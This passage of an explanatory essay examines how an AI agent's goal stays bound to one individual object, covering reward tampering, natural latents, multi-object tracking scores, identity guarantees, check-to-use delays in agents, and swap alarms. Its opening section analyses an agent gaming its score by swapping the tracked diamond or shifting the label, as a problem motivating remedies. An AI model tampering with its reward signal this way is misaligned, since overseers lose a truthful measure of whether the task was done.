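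*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses the closely related incentive to manipulate the information that a reward function receives. The incentive is weaker when the agent relies on the same observations as the reward function, because manipulating them would spoil information the agent may need. A robot that both steers by the label and is scored by it therefore has some protection. The vault's agent lacks this protection because it plans with its own predictor, while a separate tracker determines its score.

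That paper's simplest remedy is to base the reward on the full history. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only as long as it has acted that way. The paper calls this conceptually simple but perhaps impractical. For the vault, the reward could require that the camera has tracked the diamond without a break since the owner put it down. The agent would then get no reward for a replacement, or for the right diamond if a guard had briefly blocked the camera's view of it.

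Another remedy is to change what the agent predicts. It can predict where the stone that has the label now will be, and ignore where the label goes. Letting the thief in then scores 0.10, whatever the agent puts on the pedestal afterwards. Hibbard similarly shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their own utility functions will not choose to do so. An agent that judges the future by its present binding likewise gains nothing by moving the label.

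This removes the incentive but leaves three problems. If the label is already on the wrong stone, the agent will protect the wrong stone. If the agent learns from rewards that a tracker calculates afterwards, training favours any behaviour that keeps the label in place, including replacing the stone. A search can also still exploit prediction errors, for instance by choosing plans in which two diamonds pass close together and the model mispredicts which one ends up where.

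### Whether good models contain the object anyway

One reply is that any good model of the world will contain much the same objects, so a label will have something stable to attach to. Wentworth gives the example of trees. They occur in many places, and examining one tells an observer something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes this *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which it summarises as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same compact summaries of the world. If the hypothesis is right, programmers might be able to point an AI system at things it already represents. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes one such plan, which is to find the parts of the system that act like a utility function and make them refer to the user's values.

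The most precise version is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may use different latent variables to explain how the parts are connected. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: once Λ is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>;
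- redundancy: *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example when *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's latent variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from whatever latent variable the second agent uses if and only if the first agent's variable is natural. If the conditions hold only approximately, with errors of ε<sub>med</sub> and ε<sub>red</sub> bits, the second agent's variable leaves at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about the first's.

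Wentworth and Lorell don't apply the theorem to look-alikes, but it applies to them too. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be a photograph of the nurse pointing at one of two identical vials, and *X*<sub>2</sub> a photograph of the tray after somebody has shuffled them. Both photographs show the vials' shape, but only the first shows which vial is the patient's, so that variable fails the redundancy condition by a full bit. By the "only if" half of the theorem, another agent could predict both photographs equally well with a model that contains nothing corresponding to "the patient's vial". If both photographs include a serial number that the agent misreads 1 percent of the time, the redundancy error is only about 0.08 bits. If mediation also holds exactly, the other agent's model leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about which vial is the patient's, so it identifies the individual vial almost as reliably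 as the kind of object.

Individual objects are easier to tell apart in a continuous recording. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a moving teacup as a set of particles. The cup's shape is natural across time because it is the same at every moment. Its path is natural across particles because anyone who knows the shape can work out the whole cup's path from that of any one particle. Two identical cups share a shape but not a path, so the path can represent the individual. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their definition fails when a scene contains several rigid objects, because it produces a single variable covering all their shapes. Even with a better definition, if both cups pass behind a screen, the model has two path segments before the gap and two after it, and it can't use the cups' shapes to match them.

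So the reply works for kinds, but for individuals it needs a lasting mark or an unbroken record. The literature on natural latents has mostly dealt with kinds. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of dogs, and separates the general properties of dogs from the details of any specific dog. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* takes the word "teacup" to refer to a cluster of similar shapes. It also describes a test of how well clusters carry over between models, in which a clustering program was run twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's grouping contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one grouping left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, calls for a clearer distinction between categories and instances. It proposes a ball called Bluey and a dog called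 Fido as test cases, and leaves the mathematics to later posts.

Another obstacle is that the variables representing an object in the agent's model may change over time. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The cells that make it up change as it moves, so a goal tied to particular cells would lose it after a few steps. The agent has to keep moving the pointer from one group of variables to the next, so it needs a tracker within its own model.

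Learned models have not always developed their own way to keep track of individual objects. In 2021, Creswell, Kabra and colleagues built a model that divides a scene into objects and predicts how they will move. They added a module to keep the objects in a consistent order over time, and reported that other models of this type did not handle object persistence and identity satisfactorily. Five years later, GPT-6.1 could follow one of several identical cups through a shuffle without such a module, though it did so on continuous video, where the cup's path was visible.

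## Measuring and guaranteeing identity

Anyone who relies on a label needs a reason to believe it is still on the right object. Benchmark scores offer some evidence by measuring how well a tracker kept labels on the right objects in test videos. An identity guarantee offers a stronger reason by giving a condition under which a label is still on the right object, or is wrong with at most a known probability.

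### Three scores

MOTA comes from Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*. Let *N* be the number of true object positions, counting each object once in every frame where it appears. With *M* missed positions, *F* false detections and *S* label changes,

$$\text{MOTA} = 1-\frac{M+F+S}{N}$$

Bernardin and Stiefelhagen count an identity swap only in the frame where it happens. They considered assigning each object its most frequent label and counting every frame with a different label, but then the penalty for a single swap would depend on when it happened.

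Ristani, Solera and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking*, argued that some users care more about how long a tracker is right than about how often it errs. In their example, airport security follows a suspect from the lobby to the gate. One tracker changes the suspect's label once, at the checkpoint, and keeps the new label from then on, so it has the original label for 67 percent of the route. A second tracker changes the label seven times but has the original one for 83 percent of the route. The first tracker scores higher on MOTA, although police would probably catch the suspect with the second.

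Their score, IDF1, pairs each object with at most one label for the whole video. If *T* is the number of positions where an object has its paired label, and *P* is the number of positions the tracker reports,

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2T}{N+P}$$

The evaluator chooses the pairing after the fact, and chooses the one most favourable to the tracker.

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) comes from Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*. They found that among the ten best trackers on a standard pedestrian benchmark, missed and false detections affected MOTA about 99 times as much as label changes did. HOTA gives detection and labelling equal weight. For each correct detection *c*, let *a* be the number of detections with the same object and the same label, including *c* itself. Let *b* be the number of positions where that object has another label or none, and *d* the number of detections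 where that label is on another object or on nothing. Then

$$A(c)=\frac{a}{a+b+d}, \qquad \text{HOTA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_c A(c)}{C+M+F}}$$

where *C* is the number of correct detections. The published score also averages over 19 standards of how closely a detection must fit the object, which makes no difference when all positions are exact.

### One swap, three verdicts

Suppose a tracker follows two objects for 1,000 frames, detects both perfectly, and swaps their labels halfway. There are 2,000 object positions and two label changes, so MOTA is 1 − 2/2,000 = 0.999. Each label is on each object for 500 of the 1,000 frames, so IDF1 is 0.5 however the evaluator pairs them. For every detection, *a*, *b* and *d* are all 500, so *A* is 1/3 and HOTA is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

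Now suppose there is only one object, and it gets a new label halfway through. MOTA is 1 − 1/1,000, again 0.999, and IDF1 is again 0.5. But neither label is ever given to another object, so *d* is 0, *A* is 1/2 and HOTA is about 0.71. Of the three scores, only HOTA differs between this fragmentation and the swap.

The same formulas give the scores for some other cases:

| Events in 1,000 frames | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Where the first object's original label is at the end |
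|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap labels after frame 500 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.58 | On the other object |
| They swap after frame 100 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.86 | On the other object |
| They swap after frame 999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | On the other object |
| They swap after frame 500 and swap back after frame 510 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.99 | On the right object |
| One object gets a new label after frame 500 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.71 | On nothing |
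| One object leaves after frame 500, and a newcomer gets its label | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | On the newcomer |

A tracker can therefore score 0.999 on all three measures and have every label wrong when the robot delivers the vial. The tracker that corrected its swap has the lowest MOTA in the table, because the correction counts as two more label changes. Luiten and colleagues list this among nine problems with MOTA. Another is that MOTA does not count a label passing from one object to another, as in the last row.

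### What an average can promise

These papers score trackers by averaging over all objects and frames, but a goal about one object depends on whether that object's label is correct at the moment of action. The scores can still help predict this if the test videos resemble the robot's surroundings and the goal's object and moment are like a random draw from those videos.

Even then, IDF1 overstates how often a goal stays with the right object, because a nurse binds the goal at the start, whereas the evaluator picks the pairing at the end. In the case with a swap after frame 100, the evaluator pairs each label with the object it followed for the last 900 frames, and IDF1 is 0.9. A goal bound in the first frame would have been on the right object for only 100 frames. If all objects are visible from the start and detection is perfect, the first-frame pairing is one the evaluator could have chosen.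 The share of positions where the original labels are right is therefore at most IDF1, and it can be far lower.

Luiten and colleagues also define an online version of HOTA for systems that act during the video, such as self-driving cars. It scores each detection using only the frames up to that point. For two objects whose labels swap, online HOTA is about 0.81 if the swap happens after frame 100 and 0.95 if it happens after frame 900, while ordinary HOTA is 0.86 in both cases. But after a swap, the score for each new detection rises again because the label builds up a history on the wrong object.

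A more direct test for goals would attach a label to an object, check it later, and count how often the label is still on the same object. The result would depend on the delay and on how many similar-looking objects had come close in between, so an evaluator should report results separately for different delays and levels of crowding. Each result would still be an average, so it would not show whether the label on a particular patient's vial is right.

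### Keeping objects apart

The most basic guarantee is the half-separation condition, which requires that between consecutive frames, each object moves less than half the smallest distance between any two objects. It relies on movement alone, so it works even for identical objects.

A laboratory can enforce the condition with a rack that holds vials 10 centimetres apart and a limit on how fast anything may move them. It should leave a margin for missed frames. If the camera may miss *m* frames in a row, an object can move *m* + 1 times as far between sightings, so with *d* as the farthest an object moves in one frame and Δ as the smallest distance, the condition becomes

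$$2(m+1)\,d<\Delta$$

If vials are 10 centimetres apart and move at most 1 centimetre per frame, their identities can be guaranteed through three missed frames. The guarantee fails if a hand covers them for a second, or ten frames.

The robot can measure the distances and count the missed frames, but it can't confirm the speed limit from the same images. If two vials swap places between frames, they seem in the images not to have moved. Something outside the tracker has to enforce the limit, such as a motor with a known top speed or a locked compartment for each vial. With locked compartments, the robot can lose sight of the vials for hours and still know which is which, as long as nobody turns the rack around.

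### Giving each thing its own identifier

A unique mark, such as a serial number, lets a robot identify an object that nobody has been watching. This works if exactly one object carries the mark, the mark stays on that object, and the robot reads it correctly. The mark identifies only the thing it is attached to, so the serial number on a glass vial stays the same after somebody empties the vial and refills it with another patient's blood.

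Ceusters and Smith (2007) apply the idea to records in *Referent Tracking and its Applications*. Hospitals already give identifiers to patients and buildings, but refer to most other things by description. "The fracture in the leg of patient X" is ambiguous if the patient has broken the leg in two places, or twice in different years. In *referent tracking*, every individual mentioned in a record gets its own identifier, including each fracture, tumour and seizure. The system records who assigned each identifier and when. Statements about what kind of thing the individual is, or how it relates to others, are stored separately and can change while the identifier stays the same.

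The system requires that each identifier stand for exactly one individual and that no individual have more than one identifier. If two doctors separately register the same fracture, it ends up with two identifiers, which is the record-keeping version of fragmentation. If a doctor files a new fracture under the old one's identifier, that identifier stands for two individuals. Software can easily generate unique strings, but it cannot tell whether two doctors are looking at the same fracture. Ceusters and Smith acknowledge that both requirements depend on users being able and willing to give accurate information. The database researcher William Kent had described a similar ideal but considered it unfeasible.

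A fracture has no number written on it, so someone has to match the record to the bone by description or location each time. A printed serial number links a vial to its record, but someone can copy the number or put it on the wrong object.

### A diamond with another stone's number

In June 2021, the Antwerp laboratory of the Gemological Institute of America received a diamond with one of the institute's own report numbers inscribed on it. The customer wanted an updated report, for which the laboratory matches a stone to its earlier record and grades it again. As Barrie and Teuthof, who work at the laboratory, describe, the number belonged to a different diamond:

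| | Diamond in the 2010 report | Diamond received in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.502 carats | 1.497 carats |
| Diameter | 7.29–7.34 mm | 7.30–7.34 mm |
| Depth | 4.56 mm | 4.50 mm |
| Clarity | Internally flawless | Internally flawless |
| Fluorescence | None | None |
| Colour grade | D | E |
| Diamond type | Ia | IIa |

The weights differ by a third of one percent. Repolishing could explain a small loss of weight, but not a change of type, which depends on the nitrogen in the crystal. Further tests showed that the stone was natural but someone had improved its colour with high pressure and heat, while the stone in the 2010 report was untreated. The laboratory also used a microscope and found traces of an older inscription. The laboratory had examined this stone in 2013, and someone had since polished away most of the original number. The laboratory made the false number unreadable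 and inscribed "treated color" on the stone.

The number alone would have led to the wrong record, but the record also contained measurements of the stone, which exposed the fraud. Such measurements are better at catching accidental swaps than deliberate ones. If one diamond in 10,000 matches a given weight, diameter and clarity, a stone swapped in by accident will almost never match all three. But a forger can search for a stone that does, so the most useful measurements are those a forger cannot easily match or does not know about. A hospital could similarly record each vial's exact weight, or photograph the tiny scratches on its glass, along with its serial number.

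A robot can easily detect a duplicate serial number if it finds both vials that carry it. If it finds only the copy, it can't tell from the number that the vial is a copy.

### Between checking and using

Even a genuine mark that the robot reads correctly only shows which object was there when it was read. If the robot scans the vial in the left slot, turns away to prepare the drip and then takes the vial from that slot, someone may have swapped the vials in between.

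Computer security calls this weakness *time of check to time of use*. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with files. A program checks that it may use the file with a certain name, and then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, someone may have made the name refer to a different file. Operating systems offer two main remedies. A program can get a direct reference to the file, and then both check and use the file through it. Or the system can combine the check and the use into one operation, so that nothing can change in between.

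The same gap exists in AI agents that work with web pages. The agent looks at a page, a language model spends some time deciding what to do, and meanwhile the page may change. Jiang and colleagues write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the thing that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. With *s<sub>c</sub>* as the state when the agent looks and *s<sub>u</sub>* as the state when it acts, the action goes wrong if

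$$\text{Bind}(a,s_c)\neq\text{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

In one example, an advertisement loads on a news site after the agent has looked at the page, and the agent's click lands on the advertisement. Tests of ten open-source agents found this weakness across them. The proposed remedy monitors the page while the agent plans, checks for changes just before the agent acts, and cancels the action if the page has changed. This shortens the unprotected time from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but does not eliminate it.

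Agents that operate a desktop computer have a similar delay between looking and acting. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds over ten tasks. Research on the problem is still sparse, and a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers about it.

*Mind the Gap*, by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), was the first study of this gap in language-model agents. They judged that in 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks, something an agent checked could change before the agent acted. Combining the check and the action into a single tool cut the average delay between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. With all the defences together, the share of completed runs with the weakness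 fell from 12 to 8 percent. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans. The study's automatic detector found only 14 percent of the risky sequences that the agent generated, so if the 12 percent came from that detector, the true share was much higher.

How much a shorter delay helps depends on what causes the change. If someone accidentally swaps the vials about once an hour, cutting the delay from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds lowers the risk of a swap during the delay from about 0.05 percent to 0.002 percent. Someone who swaps them on purpose may be able to time the swap to fall within whatever delay remains.

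For the robot, "the left slot" and a track's label are like file names, because each can come to refer to a different object. A closed gripper gives the robot a direct reference to the vial. If the robot picks up the vial, scans it in the gripper and holds it until the drip is connected, nobody can swap it unnoticed. To combine the check and the use, engineers could build the scanner into the drip, so that the valve opens only while the scanner reads the right serial number.

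### Never using a label twice

When a track ends, a tracker with a short list of labels may reuse that track's label for the next object that appears. Any goal still bound to the label then refers to the wrong object. The same can happen after a restart if the tracker begins counting from 1 again. MOTA does not penalise this reuse, as the last row of the table of scores shows.

A tracker can prevent a reused label from redirecting a goal to the wrong object by never issuing the same label twice. Labels that combine the time an object appeared with an index are unique as long as the clock never repeats a value. Long random strings also work, because the chance that two are the same is negligible.

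This guarantee is easy to provide but narrow. It ensures that the tracker will not issue the label again for a new object after the track ends. A robot that still has the old label then finds no object and has a reason to ask. However, the guarantee does not prevent errors that occur without issuing a label. Two tracks can still swap identities, and a coasting track can still drift onto another vial, which then gets that track's label. Re-identification also weakens the guarantee, because it is designed to return an old label to an object that looks like the right one.

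### A limit on the probability of error

When nothing keeps the objects apart and nobody can scan them all the time, a robot can still limit how likely a label is to be wrong. Suppose each encounter between look-alikes swaps the labels with a probability of at most ε<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub> and so on. A label that was right at the start can be wrong only if at least one swap happened, so

$$P(\text{label wrong after } n \text{ encounters})\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\cdots+\varepsilon_n$$

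The formula used earlier for accumulating doubt gives an exact probability but assumes that encounters are independent. Adding up the risks of the encounters gives an upper limit that holds even if they aren't, for example because the same poor lighting affects all of them. The two results are close when the total is small. After 50 encounters with a 0.1 percent risk each, the limit is 5 percent and the formula gives 4.9 percent.

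The robot can stay within the limit by adding the risk of each encounter to a running total. When the total would exceed what the next action allows, the robot scans the vial and resets the total to the scanner's error rate.

This works only if the robot notices every encounter and the figure for each one is a true upper limit. If a nurse blocks the robot's view of an encounter, the robot leaves it out of the total. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of such a run would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5 percent.

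The risk of error in a single encounter can be much higher than the average error rate. Suppose 5 percent of encounters happen on crowded trays and lead to a swap 20 percent of the time, while the rest never do. The average error rate is then 1 percent, but using that figure for every encounter would underestimate the risk to a vial on a crowded tray by a factor of 20.

### Probabilities that match the facts

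A tracker's probabilities are *calibrated* if the labels it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. The robot can then compare the probability directly with the threshold for acting.

Calibration is an average too. A tracker could report 90 percent confidence on all trays while being right 99 percent of the time on quiet trays and 81 percent on crowded ones. If the two kinds of tray are equally common, the tracker is perfectly calibrated overall, but the robot would act too readily on crowded trays and too rarely on quiet ones. A calibrated tracker can also be uninformative. After two look-alikes have mixed completely, a probability of 50 percent for each label is calibrated but does not help the robot choose.

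Engineers can check calibration by comparing the tracker's probabilities with later scans. In 100 scans of labels rated 0.9, the share found correct typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so this check would reveal a large error but not a small one. If the robot scans only uncertain labels, engineers cannot measure how often the labels rated as certain are wrong. The robot should therefore also scan some labels at random, including ones rated 1. These scans would reveal that a particle filter has lost one of its two peaks, since half of the labels it rates as certain could be wrong.

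Calibration can fail when conditions change, such as when a ward buys more vials of the same model. It can also fail when an agent uses the tracker's probabilities to choose plans, because the search favours plans for which those probabilities are too high.

### Alarms

An alarm alerts the robot when a label may have become unreliable, but does not prevent the error. *The Detection and Rectification for Identity-Switch Based on the Unfalsified Control* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alarm based on changes in appearance. Unfalsified control is a control engineering method that keeps a candidate only until the data contradict it. The tracker saves a numerical description of each object's appearance every five frames and keeps the last 30. It compares the current description with the older ones and calculates how much the result varies over time. A brief obstruction changes this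 variation only slightly, but a lasting change in appearance raises it. If the variation stays above a threshold for more than ten frames, the tracker flags the track as having moved to another object.

The tracker then searches the current frame for something that looks almost exactly like the object did before the switch. If it finds a match, it restores the old label. Otherwise, it assigns a new label so the track does not continue under a wrong one.

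On a test set of pedestrian videos with 554 label changes, the alarm detected 51.62 percent and missed the other 268 or so. The tracker repaired 23.1 percent of the detected changes (about 66) and gave the other 76.9 percent (about 220) new labels. These two percentages add up to 100, so they must refer only to the detected cases. A new label is still useful to a robot with a goal about one object, because it turns a silent swap into a fragmentation that the robot can notice.

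The false positive rate was 5.3 percent. If this is the share of correct labels that set off the alarm, and 1 percent of all labels are wrong, then about 9 percent of labels with an alarm are wrong, compared with about 0.5 percent of those without one. The absence of an alarm therefore only halves the risk. An alarm is enough reason to scan the object before an irreversible action, but not to change the label automatically.

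The alarm also comes late. In the example Huang and colleagues describe, a switch happened at frame 40 and the alarm sounded at frame 53. The best threshold differed between videos, and they found no way to set it in advance.

*ARC-SORT*, a 2026 tracker, flags two tracks as entangled as soon as swapping their sightings would barely lower the matching score. It did so about 3 times per video on sports recordings and 26 times on dance recordings, and the ambiguity typically lasted a single frame. On the sports validation videos, the repairs that followed raised HOTA by 1.68 points for basketball, where players constantly cross, but by only 0.18 for football, where most label changes happen because a player leaves the picture, which does not trigger the flag.

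When vials are identical, an alarm based on appearance never sounds, because the track can move to the other vial without any change in appearance. An alarm based on close decisions can still sound, since it also uses positions. But it would have missed the earlier case in which a nurse slid two vials toward each other and pulled them apart again, because the wrong match fitted the predictions exactly.
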